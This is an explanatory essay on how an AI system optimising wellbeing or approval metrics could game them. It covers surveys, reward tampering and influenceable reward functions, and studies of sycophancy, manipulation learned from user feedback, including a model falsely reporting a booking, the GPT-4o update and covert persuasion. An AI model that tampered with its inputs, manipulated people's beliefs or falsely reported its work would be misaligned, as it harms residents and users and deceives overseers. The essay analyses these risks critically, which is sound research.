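Frey and Gallus worried that politicians could adjust a happiness index. An AI system that runs public services could have far more power over its score, because it might decide whom a survey reaches, what residents read and who gets a flat. Input control is a system's power to change the answers, data or people that determine its score. With enough input control, a system could reach almost any target without improving anyone's life.

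### Seven ways to add half a point

Suppose an AI system runs the services of a region with 1,000 people. Their average life satisfaction is 6.5, and officials tell the system to raise it to 7.0. To do that, it must raise the sum of their answers by 500 points, from 6,500 to 7,000.

Getting there by making residents better off is hard. Unemployment is associated with a drop of about 0.7 points, so finding jobs for 100 unemployed residents might add 70 points in total, which raises the average by 0.07. The system has at least seven easier ways to raise the average. The effects in these examples are invented, but they show how small an effect each one needs.

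The simplest way for the system to raise its score is to leave people out. Suppose 900 residents average 7.0 and another 100 average 2. Leaving out the 100 raises the overall average from 6.5 to 7.0. Nobody's life has improved, and the 100 may get less help now that their answers don't count. An observer who compares the survey with the population register will see that 100 people are missing. The problem is harder to notice if the system moves the survey to an app that those 100 people don't use, because a 90% response rate would look excellent, far above that of the ONS's mostly online survey.

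The system could also change when and how it surveys residents. It could put the life satisfaction question before the questions about debt and illness, telephone people instead of sending a web form, and call on Sunday instead of Monday. If each change added 0.17 points, the three together would reach the target. Residents would answer sincerely, but their lives would be unchanged. An observer could detect this by giving a random half of the residents the old survey on the old day.

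Answers also depend on what people compare their lives with. The system could raise scores by filling the local news with stories about poorer regions and leaving out the new villas across the river. A woman who stops envying her neighbours may then feel better every day, or she may feel the same and grade her life less strictly. Prati and Senik's method can help an observer tell which has happened. If she answered 6 last year and 7 this year, but now remembers last year as a 7 too, her grading has probably become more generous. But the system may also have influenced her memories.

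A fourth route is to change what people believe. Suppose 500 residents know that their pension fund has lost a third of its money, and the worry takes one point off each of their scores. If the system convinces them that the fund has recovered, it gains 500 points. The residents worry less, but they also stop saving and will be poorer in old age. The survey doesn't show this, so an observer would need the fund's accounts from a source the system doesn't control.

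The system could instead survey people when they are in a good mood, perhaps an hour after the local team wins or a tax refund arrives. A comedy clip was enough to cheer up the Warwick students, though people's judgement of their whole lives probably changes less than their mood. Residents get a pleasant hour at most. Surveying a second group at random times would show that the timing had raised the score.

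Changing what people want lasts longer. Suppose 250 residents long to move to the city, and frustration lowers each of their scores by two points. The system hides adverts for city jobs until they lose interest, which again adds 500 points and deliberately creates adaptive preferences. The residents are less frustrated, but they have lost a life they might have chosen. An observer would struggle to notice, because the residents would sincerely say they like where they live. The evidence would be in records of what they used to want and which adverts the system hid.

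Finally, the system can change who lives in the region. It could force out the 100 people who average 2 by raising their rents, and then offer their flats to newcomers who average 7. The new total is 6,500 − 200 + 700 = 7,000. The survey is complete and accurate, but nobody who stayed is better off and 100 people have lost their homes. A study that followed the same people, including those who left, would show this, but the annual average would not.

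The usual checks on survey quality would miss most of these routes. Researchers judge wellbeing questions by their reliability and construct validity, according to the review chapter *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*. Construct validity is whether a measure relates to other things as expected if it captures what it is meant to. The 900 people left in the survey would probably give similar answers two weeks later, so the survey would look as reliable as before. Residents who had forgotten about the city would also seem content to their friends, so the survey would look valid too.

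### Output per hour

Suppose 500 of the residents work 40 hours a week and together produce $800,000 of value added, or $40 an hour. Officials want $45.

| Route | What changes in the data | What changes for people | Could an observer tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclassify 100 cleaners, who produce $20 an hour, as outside contractors | The other 400 workers average $45 | The work is the same, but the cleaners may lose benefits | Yes, by counting everyone who works on the site |
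| Have people record 35.6 hours and work 40 | Recorded hours fall from 20,000 to 17,800 | People may lose 4.4 hours' pay a week | Yes, from door or computer logs, unless the system controls those too |
| Raise prices so that value added rises by 12.5% | The same goods count as $900,000 | Customers pay more | Yes, if statisticians correct for the price rise |
| Persuade customers to buy things they don't need, with no extra hours of work | Value added rises to $900,000 | Customers waste money | Hardly, because the sales are real |

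### Reward tampering and feedback tampering

AI researchers have studied input control mostly in reinforcement learning, a way of training software in which a program gives the system numerical rewards and the system becomes more likely to take actions that earn more. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term reward tampering for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward.

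They analyse it with diagrams in which each arrow means that one thing can affect another. For the region, the path that officials have in mind is:

action → residents' lives → survey answers → score

Three other paths also lead from the system's actions to its score:

- Input tampering: action → mailing list or questionnaire → survey answers → score. The scoring program works correctly but receives misleading information.
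- Direct tampering with the reward function, the program that computes the score: action → scoring program → score. For example, the system could edit the code so that every answer counts as a 10.
- Feedback tampering: action → officials' opinions → scoring program → score. The system could persuade officials that very low answers are mistakes, so that they remove such answers from the formula themselves.

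A system can gain from influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from the system's actions to its score. If officials remove every path through the mailing list, the system has no incentive to tamper with the list. A remaining path doesn't prove that an incentive exists, because an arrow in the diagram shows only that one thing can affect another.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated robot on a grid. Its user wants it to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the scoring program mistakenly rewards rocks at first. If the robot visits the user's square, the user corrects the program. Two other squares let the robot switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The robot gets the most reward by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting both rocks and diamonds.

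In another version, the program scores the robot by the four squares its camera can see, and the robot can stick pictures of diamonds to the lens. The robot gets the most reward by covering the whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

Fake pictures also make it harder for the robot to find its way, because it needs the camera to navigate. Similarly, a system that used the life satisfaction survey to decide where to open clinics would lose useful information if it corrupted the answers. But if the system could get that information from hospital and payroll records, it could corrupt the survey without that loss. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect a stronger incentive to tamper when a system and its scoring program use different information.

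Only some of the seven routes are clearly tampering. Dropping people from the survey, rewording it and timing it to suit people's moods are input tampering, because they change how the answers relate to people's lives. Replacing unhappy residents with happier newcomers is not, because the survey average is still correct for whoever lives there. Everitt and colleagues would class that as gaming a badly specified goal. Changing what residents want is harder to classify, since the answers still match how satisfied people are.

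The classification depends on what the designers intended. Two of the grid's squares are part of the scoring program only because somebody decided that they are. Officials would similarly have to say in advance which influences on residents are part of the system's job. Everitt and colleagues describe designs that remove the incentive to tamper under certain assumptions, but they say that choosing a good goal remains an open problem.

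### Whose judgement should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, deal with systems that can change what people want. In their model, every action can change both the world and a person's state of mind, which they call θ. This covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each state of mind has its own reward function:

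R_θ(s, a, s′) = the value that a person in state of mind θ gives to action a, which changes the world from s to s′

The same action can be good by one reward function and bad by another. In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but he rates it at +100 once he believes them.

If the system scores each step by Bob's opinion at that moment, three steps of conspiracy content add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and every further step adds 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objected at the start.

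The total value of a plan is the sum of R_θ over all its steps, so the designers have to decide which θ to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back on everything | Earlier objections count for nothing |
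| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | The system gets no credit for helping people grow beyond that, and can still influence them in unwanted ways |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must not change how their state of mind develops | Inaction may be almost the only thing allowed |
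| Myopic reward | The person at each moment, with the system looking only one step ahead | Some unwanted influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that designers consider right | Somebody has to choose that version, and the system can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | Inaction may be the only thing allowed |

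Relying on a person's initial judgement is unsafe, even though the system seems to gain nothing by changing that judgement. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. A system that follows his initial judgement will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though by then he rates every step at −10.

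The instruction to reach 7.0 by the end of the year is closest to final reward, because officials count only how residents judge their lives in December. The wish some residents had in January to leave for the city does not count. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual method of training chat assistants on people's ratings of finished answers also resembles final reward.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a campaign to change residents' ambitions would lower average satisfaction by 0.6 points for a year, because the change upsets people at first, and then raise it by 0.5 points in every later year. A system that plans one year ahead will reject the campaign, but one that plans three years ahead will adopt it, because the total change over three years is −0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.4. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases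 in which people can move from one state of mind to another but can't return. If people's average reward is higher in the new state than it could be in the old one, changing them becomes the best plan once the system looks far enough ahead.

But planning only a short way ahead is also risky. Clickbait, for example, pleases a reader today but makes them trust the site less tomorrow. A system that plans only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, which a system that plans further ahead will avoid.

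ParetoUD is the most careful of the eight objectives. (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".) A plan has to meet two conditions:

1. Every version of the person considers the plan at least as good as inaction.
2. No other plan that meets the first condition is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this rule would often mean doing nothing. They slightly overstate the problem when they say that inaction always satisfies the rule. Inaction always meets the first condition, but it fails the second whenever some plan would help one version of the person without making things worse for another.

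Their complaint is still a good one, because ParetoUD gives a veto to every version of a person that the system could produce, including versions that only a harmful plan would produce. If the system could turn a resident into a fanatic who hated books, the fanatic's view could block a reading course for the resident who exists now.

Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, which prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

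### Manipulation, education and therapy

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can look much better in a different story. Suppose an unfit man rates his first exercise class at −100 and every later one at +100. The calculation is the same as Bob's, but many people would be glad that somebody talked him into going. We therefore can't tell good influence from bad by the reward function alone.

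Society can't do without influence either. Schools try to teach children fairness and self-control, and health campaigns try to discourage smoking. Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern how AI systems influence people's preferences, since preventing that influence altogether is implausible. Several tests can help tell education or therapy from manipulation, but all have exceptions.

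One test is whether the person approves afterwards. Kanwal and Tran call this reflective endorsement, and they measure it by how dissatisfied the person would be with everything that happened, judged by their final preferences. The test rules out changes that people come to regret. But successful manipulation can easily pass it, as in the case of Bob the conspiracy theorist, who is happy with how things turned out.

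Carroll and colleagues give a more ordinary example. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her to eat better. She ends up enjoying fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied. Kanwal and Tran would not rely on approval alone in such a case, and also want limits on manipulation, distorted beliefs and conflict between what people want now and what they value in the long run.

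Another approach is to ask whether the person agreed beforehand. Someone with severe social anxiety who sees a therapist has asked for help to want company more and fear it less. Alice never agreed to let her assistant talk her out of her worries. But a six-year-old can't agree beforehand to how school will change her, and a man who grew up in a sect may refuse the information that would help him most.

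It also matters whether the influence would still work if people knew its purpose. A good maths teacher gives reasons that pupils can question, and the lesson works just as well if they know what the teacher is trying to do. Hiding job adverts from residents works only until they find out. This test is useful but imperfect, because a catchy advertising tune can sway people who know what it is for.

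A last test is whether people can change their minds again. Someone taught to read can later read attacks on her teacher's opinions, but a system that controls the news can make it harder for residents to reconsider what it has led them to believe.

Suppose a careers adviser shows the 250 residents accurate wages and rents in the city, and they decide to stay. Their satisfaction might rise by two points each, just as it did when the system hid the adverts. But the adviser's influence would be open, and the residents could check the figures and leave next year.

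A harder case would be a system that showed people true stories about the city but chose only those about crime, for their effect. An observer could ask whether it would as readily have shown them that rents there had fallen.

Openness and the freedom to reconsider seem to matter more than later approval, which is least informative when the system has had the most influence. Officials also couldn't solve the problem by adding a survey question about whether residents approve of how they have changed, because the system could influence the answers too.

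### A society that pursues what it can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how this could happen to a whole society without a dramatic takeover. He starts from the difference between persuading someone to vote for a candidate and helping them work out whether they should. A system can learn persuasion by trial and error, because the result is easy to measure soon afterwards. Helping someone judge which candidate would lead to the society they want requires understanding why the help works.

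He makes the same contrast between raising a person's reported life satisfaction and helping them live a good life, and between lowering reported crime and preventing crime. Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Machine learning widens the gap by letting them test far more strategies. Christiano expects roughly this sequence:

1. AI systems pursue proxies such as profit, fewer complaints to the police and voters' approval of new laws. At first this does a lot of good, and people really do get richer.
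2. The proxies come apart from what people care about. The police, for example, create a false sense of security, hide their failures and suppress complaints.
3. People notice some of the problems, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses.
4. The systems become too complicated for people to correct by reasoning about them. Corrections then also depend on trial and error, and so on another measurable goal.
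5. People gradually lose the ability to steer society, and there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

In the region, an auditor might notice the 100 missing people and restore them to the survey. The system could then manipulate the timing of the questions, and later what residents believe. Eventually the auditor might need an AI tool to check for so many possible manipulations. If officials judged that tool by how reassuring they found its reports, it would have the same weakness as the system it was checking.

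The scenario is an argument about incentives, with no data to show how likely it is. In a comment on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman doubted that a society would stay long in the middle of this sequence. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo most of the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly all control.

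Shulman also quoted an earlier passage in which Christiano discussed a system that aims to make its sensors show good things happening. Such a system could improve the world or control what reaches the sensors, and the second is often easier because it faces fewer real-world constraints. Christiano replied that he thought people would more likely than not solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even where they failed, he thought they would probably avoid crude sabotage of sensors for a long time, because most forms of it leave early signs that a weaker AI could recognise.

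That reply is more reassuring about some routes than others. An auditor with modest software could find 100 people missing from a register. If 250 people slowly lost interest in leaving, there would be far fewer signs of it, and officials might welcome those signs as evidence that the region had become a better place to live.

### Understanding what people meant

One objection is that a system clever enough to do all this would know that officials didn't want it to. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) describes doomsday scenarios about AI programmed to be friendly as "logically incoherent". People who share this view ask how a machine could outwit everyone on Earth yet fail to see that "make people happy" includes giving people some say in it.

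Language models have strengthened the first half of this objection. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that these models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they have to grasp ideas such as helpfulness and honesty early on. But the essay adds that a system can understand these ideas without being motivated by them.

Matthew Barnett sums up the resulting dispute in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. One side says that writers such as Yudkowsky expected common sense to be very hard for machines, and should admit that it turned out fairly easy. The other side replies, in Barnett's paraphrase, that the argument was about getting an AI "to care about human values in the first place".

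Both sides have a point. Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2006 that the smiley-face machine would not be making a mistake, so the reply is not a new excuse. But his example of the smiling pictures was about how little a set of labels shows about what people want. A model that already understands human ideas needs fewer labels, and developers can use that understanding to train it, for instance by having it judge answers against written principles.

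The gap between understanding and motivation comes from how training works. Suppose developers test two versions of the region's AI system, both of which understand perfectly well that officials want residents to live better:

1. The first version finds jobs for 100 people, and the average rises to 6.57.
2. The second version drops 100 people from the survey, and the average rises to 7.0.
3. The training program receives only the numbers 6.57 and 7.0. It adjusts the system to behave more like the second version.

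None of these steps rewards the first version for doing what officials meant. A better understanding of people can even help the second version, because it can predict which omissions an auditor will overlook. Tax advisers can similarly use their knowledge of exactly what a law is for to find a loophole.

A capable system won't necessarily cheat. A model trained on human writing and also trained to be honest may refuse to drop anyone from the survey. Rewarding it for the score would then work against that earlier training, and the argument alone doesn't establish which would have the stronger effect. If officials asked the system whether they had meant it to leave out the 100 people, it could correctly answer no and still leave them out.

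## Evidence from recommender systems and chat assistants

Nobody has yet used an AI system to raise a region's life satisfaction, so nobody has seen whether one would raise the measure by finding jobs for unemployed people or by dropping them from the survey. But two kinds of software already learn from human reactions that they also influence. Recommender systems choose which posts and videos people see, and companies adjust these systems based on what people watch, share and comment on. Developers train chat assistants partly on how users rate the answers.

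### Wellbeing metrics at Facebook and YouTube

In late 2017 Facebook published a blog post about research on social media and wellbeing. The research suggested that exchanging messages with friends can make people feel better, while scrolling passively can make them feel worse. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, then gave its product teams a new goal. Instead of helping people find relevant content, they were to help them have "more meaningful social interactions". Jonathan Stray reconstructs what happened next in Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*:

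1. Facebook wanted to improve users' wellbeing, and chose meaningful interactions as a proxy for it.
2. It asked a panel of thousands of people which content they had found most meaningful.
3. Engineers used the answers to build a model that predicted which posts would lead to meaningful interactions.
4. The News Feed, Facebook's main page, showed those posts higher up.

Each step could lose part of the original aim. The first step relied on earlier research, but people who chat with friends online may have been happier to begin with. A prediction model can make mistakes that the panel would not, such as promoting a post that starts a long family quarrel. Users had no say in which metric Facebook chose, even though they supplied the data.

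Facebook gave up some engagement. It estimated that related changes to its video product cut the time people spent on the site by about 5% in the last quarter of 2017, or 50 million hours a day. But people who spend less time on Facebook aren't necessarily better off, and Stray found no public account of how the changes affected wellbeing.

*A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* notes that the Facebook Files, a collection of leaked company documents, appeared three years after the new metric and showed that many aspects of social media still harmed users. This doesn't prove that the metric made things worse, because nobody outside the company knows how users would have fared without it.

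YouTube spent 2012 to 2016 trying to reach a billion hours of viewing a day. It also penalised clickbait, and around 2015 it began adding measures of "user satisfaction" and "social responsibility" to the score its software maximised. According to a book by the investor John Doerr that Stray cites, viewing fell after the clickbait penalty but recovered within a few months as people looked for more satisfying videos. YouTube has not said exactly what the two measures contain, so outsiders can't tell whether they did any good.

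### What people choose and what they wish they chose

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) helps explain why engagement is a poor guide. The experiment compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. For example, someone might be drawn to a sensational political opinion piece but wish she read balanced reporting.

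People were more likely to choose the content they actually wanted, and they enjoyed it more. But they felt their time was less well spent, did not feel better off, and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A recommender system that learned only from clicks and enjoyment would have favoured the sensational article.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in posts with how prominently the social network X showed those posts in the feeds of 715 American users. They describe engagement as, at best, an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold, and they trace the feed's mismatch with those values to tensions in what people engage with.

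### Training on simulated approval

Chat assistants can learn from a more direct signal, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users give to an answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train on that signal alone. They had a small, safety-trained language model talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained it to give more answers like the ones these users had approved and fewer like the ones they had disliked.

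The model behaved well in nearly all cases at the start, but it picked up harmful habits within a few rounds:

- Booking a trip. The booking tool failed, but the user could not see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to put the user off instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
- Talking about personal problems. Some users were tempted by drugs or violence and approved of encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them.
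- Discussing politics. The model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

In another version, only 2% of users in the conversations about personal problems rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Harm of this kind would barely change an average. If manipulation lowered life satisfaction by three points for 2% of a population, the average would fall by only 0.06 points, and the approval rate would go up. The trained models also often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and abusive language.

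Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These results show what a model can learn from approval, but not how often models in real products learn it. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and their descriptions of susceptible users included hints, such as that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Susceptible people may be harder to identify in real life. The model they used is also long out of date, although the incentive to please users doesn't depend on the model's age.

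### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. Users soon complained of sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

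OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a second statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which involved memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

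OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results generally looked good, both in automated evaluations and in A/B tests, in which some users try a new version while others keep the old one. A few testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive results. A/B tests that measure whether users like a model are bad at detecting flattery, because flattery is one reason they like it.

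OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It still shows that a company with a lot of data can mistake users' approval for improvement.

### Flattery and quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery is by giving 11 leading models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 disputes from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

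Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI assistant. For half of them the assistant endorsed what they had done, and for the other half it disapproved. People who talked to the flattering assistant differed from the others in several ways:

- They were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale.
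- They were less willing to apologise or put things right, by about half a point.
- They rated the quality of the answers 9% higher.
- They were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions.

The other two experiments used imaginary disputes. In one, some participants learned that the advice came from an AI system, while others believed a person had written it. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Labelling advice as "written by AI" would therefore probably not protect people from its influence.

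Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral assistant because users often took neutral replies as agreement. Part of the difference may therefore come from the critical assistant making people doubt themselves. The experiments also measured people's intentions after one conversation and didn't follow up to see who apologised. Some people are right not to apologise, so less willingness to make peace isn't always a bad outcome.

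### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed two of these gaps by adding a neutral assistant and following people for three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three assistants used the same underlying model with different instructions, and a second step removed any leftover praise from the neutral assistant's answers.

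People with the flattering assistant felt more understood and were in a better mood after their conversations than people with the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did, so they seem to have judged that time more harshly.

The most likely reason is that people compared the assistant with the humans in their lives. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by those humans than by the assistant, but the gap was only 0.13 points in the flattering group. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that the narrower gap accounts for about 41% of the difference in social satisfaction.

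Which assistant an AI developer preferred would depend on the measure it used. The flattering assistant got higher ratings after each conversation. People's emotional wellbeing over the study did not differ between the three assistants. The flattering assistant did worse only on the question about people's social lives.

The harm was small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. Ibrahim and colleagues also picked topics where praise could do harm, so the effect may be weaker when people ask about recipes or spreadsheets. Ruan and colleagues point out that the study mainly compares flattering AI with neutral AI, even though one group used no AI. It therefore provides little evidence on whether people are better off asking a chatbot for advice than not asking one.

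Giving people a choice of assistant may not help much. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

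### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

Experiments can show causes, but paid participants may not behave like ordinary users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic and two other institutions, used AI to classify the conversations without reading them directly. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

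Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases each day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software.

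Claude seldom invented falsehoods. More often, it emphatically agreed with a user's suspicion, for example that a colleague was spying on them, which encouraged the user to add more.

Sharma and colleagues then turned to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true of all three kinds of risk. The ratings differed, however, when there were signs that the harm had actually happened:

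| What seemed to have happened | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had taken on a moral judgement that was not their own | Well below average |
| The user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message written by the AI and regretting it | Well below average |

People could mark down advice they had come to regret. But someone who now wrongly believes that a colleague is spying on them has no reason to give a thumbs-down because, like Kagan's deceived businessman, they don't know about the mistake.

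Anthropic's training system did not fully copy this bias. Developers guide training with preference models, which predict which answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite bad answers, and had it choose among up to 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed how common harmful answers were. The preference model had learned from standards of honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why it did better than approval alone would have.

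The ratings come from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer. The classifier also makes mistakes, though its severity ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. Most of the conversations it flagged carried only a risk of harm. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of the December conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because people don't always return to say what happened.

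### When approval is a good sign

User ratings still contain useful information. As OpenAI noted, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user can easily tell that a translation is unreadable or that a link doesn't work. But when someone asks whether they treated their sister fairly, a flattering answer can feel just like a wise one, so their approval is a much weaker sign that the answer helped them.

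Asking for ratings later helps in some cases. People who read what they actually wanted, instead of what they ideally wanted, were less inclined to use the service again, so a company that measured return visits might have noticed the problem. But people who were flattered about their quarrels were more inclined to return. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction would therefore correct the first problem but could make flattery worse.

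### Covert persuasion in ordinary conversations

A separate fear is that a company or government could use a popular assistant to change a whole population's opinions without anyone noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters from three American states. The participants used a specially built assistant for four weeks to get used to it. Velez and colleagues then randomly divided them into three groups for another eight weeks:

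- One group's assistant quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- Another group kept the ordinary assistant.
- The last group also kept the ordinary assistant, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument would shift about 1 percentage point of voters and the open conversation about 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

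The effect was weak partly because the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances.

But low exposure explains only part of the difference. The covert instruction raised the share of people who heard a relevant argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people it reached, which is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations.

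Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas many people heard the covert arguments weeks before the final survey. Among participants who had a suitable conversation within a day of that survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. This comparison isn't randomized, but it suggests that some of the influence fades.

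People whose assistant covertly tried to persuade them were slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it. This gives companies a reason to avoid covert persuasion, though users might find it harder to stop using an assistant that their government runs.

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a hidden instruction in a chatbot can easily change public opinion in a country, but it is weaker evidence about a system that steers by people's satisfaction. Velez and colleagues gave the assistant a restrained instruction and did not train it on the wording that changed the most minds. They also had it argue against people's existing views, so it had to wait for the right subject to come up. A flattering assistant doesn't have to wait, because users bring up their own quarrels and already hope to hear that they were right.

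None of these studies can show how approval-seeking AI affects a whole population's wellbeing over several years. Adding up the effects on individuals could give the wrong answer, because people also affect each other. If a flattering assistant makes a woman less patient with her friends, they may become lonelier even if they never use it. If her friends use one too, each may find the others less understanding. A trial that assigns assistants to scattered individuals would miss most of this. Researchers could compare whole towns or schools instead, but would need to follow them for much longer than three weeks.

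## AI as the instrument that measures wellbeing

In the cases discussed so far, people mostly supplied the answers themselves, even when a system had influenced them. AI can also produce wellbeing figures without asking anyone. It can estimate mood from what people write, infer emotions from faces, voices or heart rates, or predict how someone would answer a survey. A governing system could use any of these methods to measure its own results.

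### Mood from text

*Measuring Social Well Being in The Big Data Era* (2015) presented measuring wellbeing as a choice between "asking" and "listening". A survey question can influence the answer, but people post on social media unprompted. The paper's proposed index drew on more than 143 million tweets from Italy.

Early programs counted how often words from a list of positive words appeared in an area's tweets, and treated a higher share as a sign of a happier place. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) checked several methods against 1.73 million Gallup survey responses from 1,208 US counties. With two popular word lists, counties with more positive language had lower life satisfaction (correlations of −0.21 and −0.27).

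A few common words caused much of the error. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive words counted using one word list, and people used them more in poorer and less satisfied counties. Removing those three words changed the list's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to +0.13.

A machine-learning model trained to find which language went with high Gallup scores did better, reaching correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 with the survey measures it predicted best. But it needed a large survey to learn from, and none of the methods predicted worry well.

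Newer systems use language models that take whole posts into account. The Human Flourishing Geographic Index, which covers 61 countries, works roughly like this:

1. People label a sample of tweets by hand for qualities such as life satisfaction. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025) gives the number as 4,581.
2. Engineers use the labels to train a small language model further.
3. The model scores every post on each quality. According to *Feeling Left Behind?* (2026), a clear expression of life satisfaction gets 1, a moderate or ambiguous one gets 0.5, the opposite gets −1, and a post on another subject gets 0.
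4. Researchers combine the scores by place and year.

A lukewarm post such as "life's all right, I suppose" could therefore count as half a point of satisfaction.

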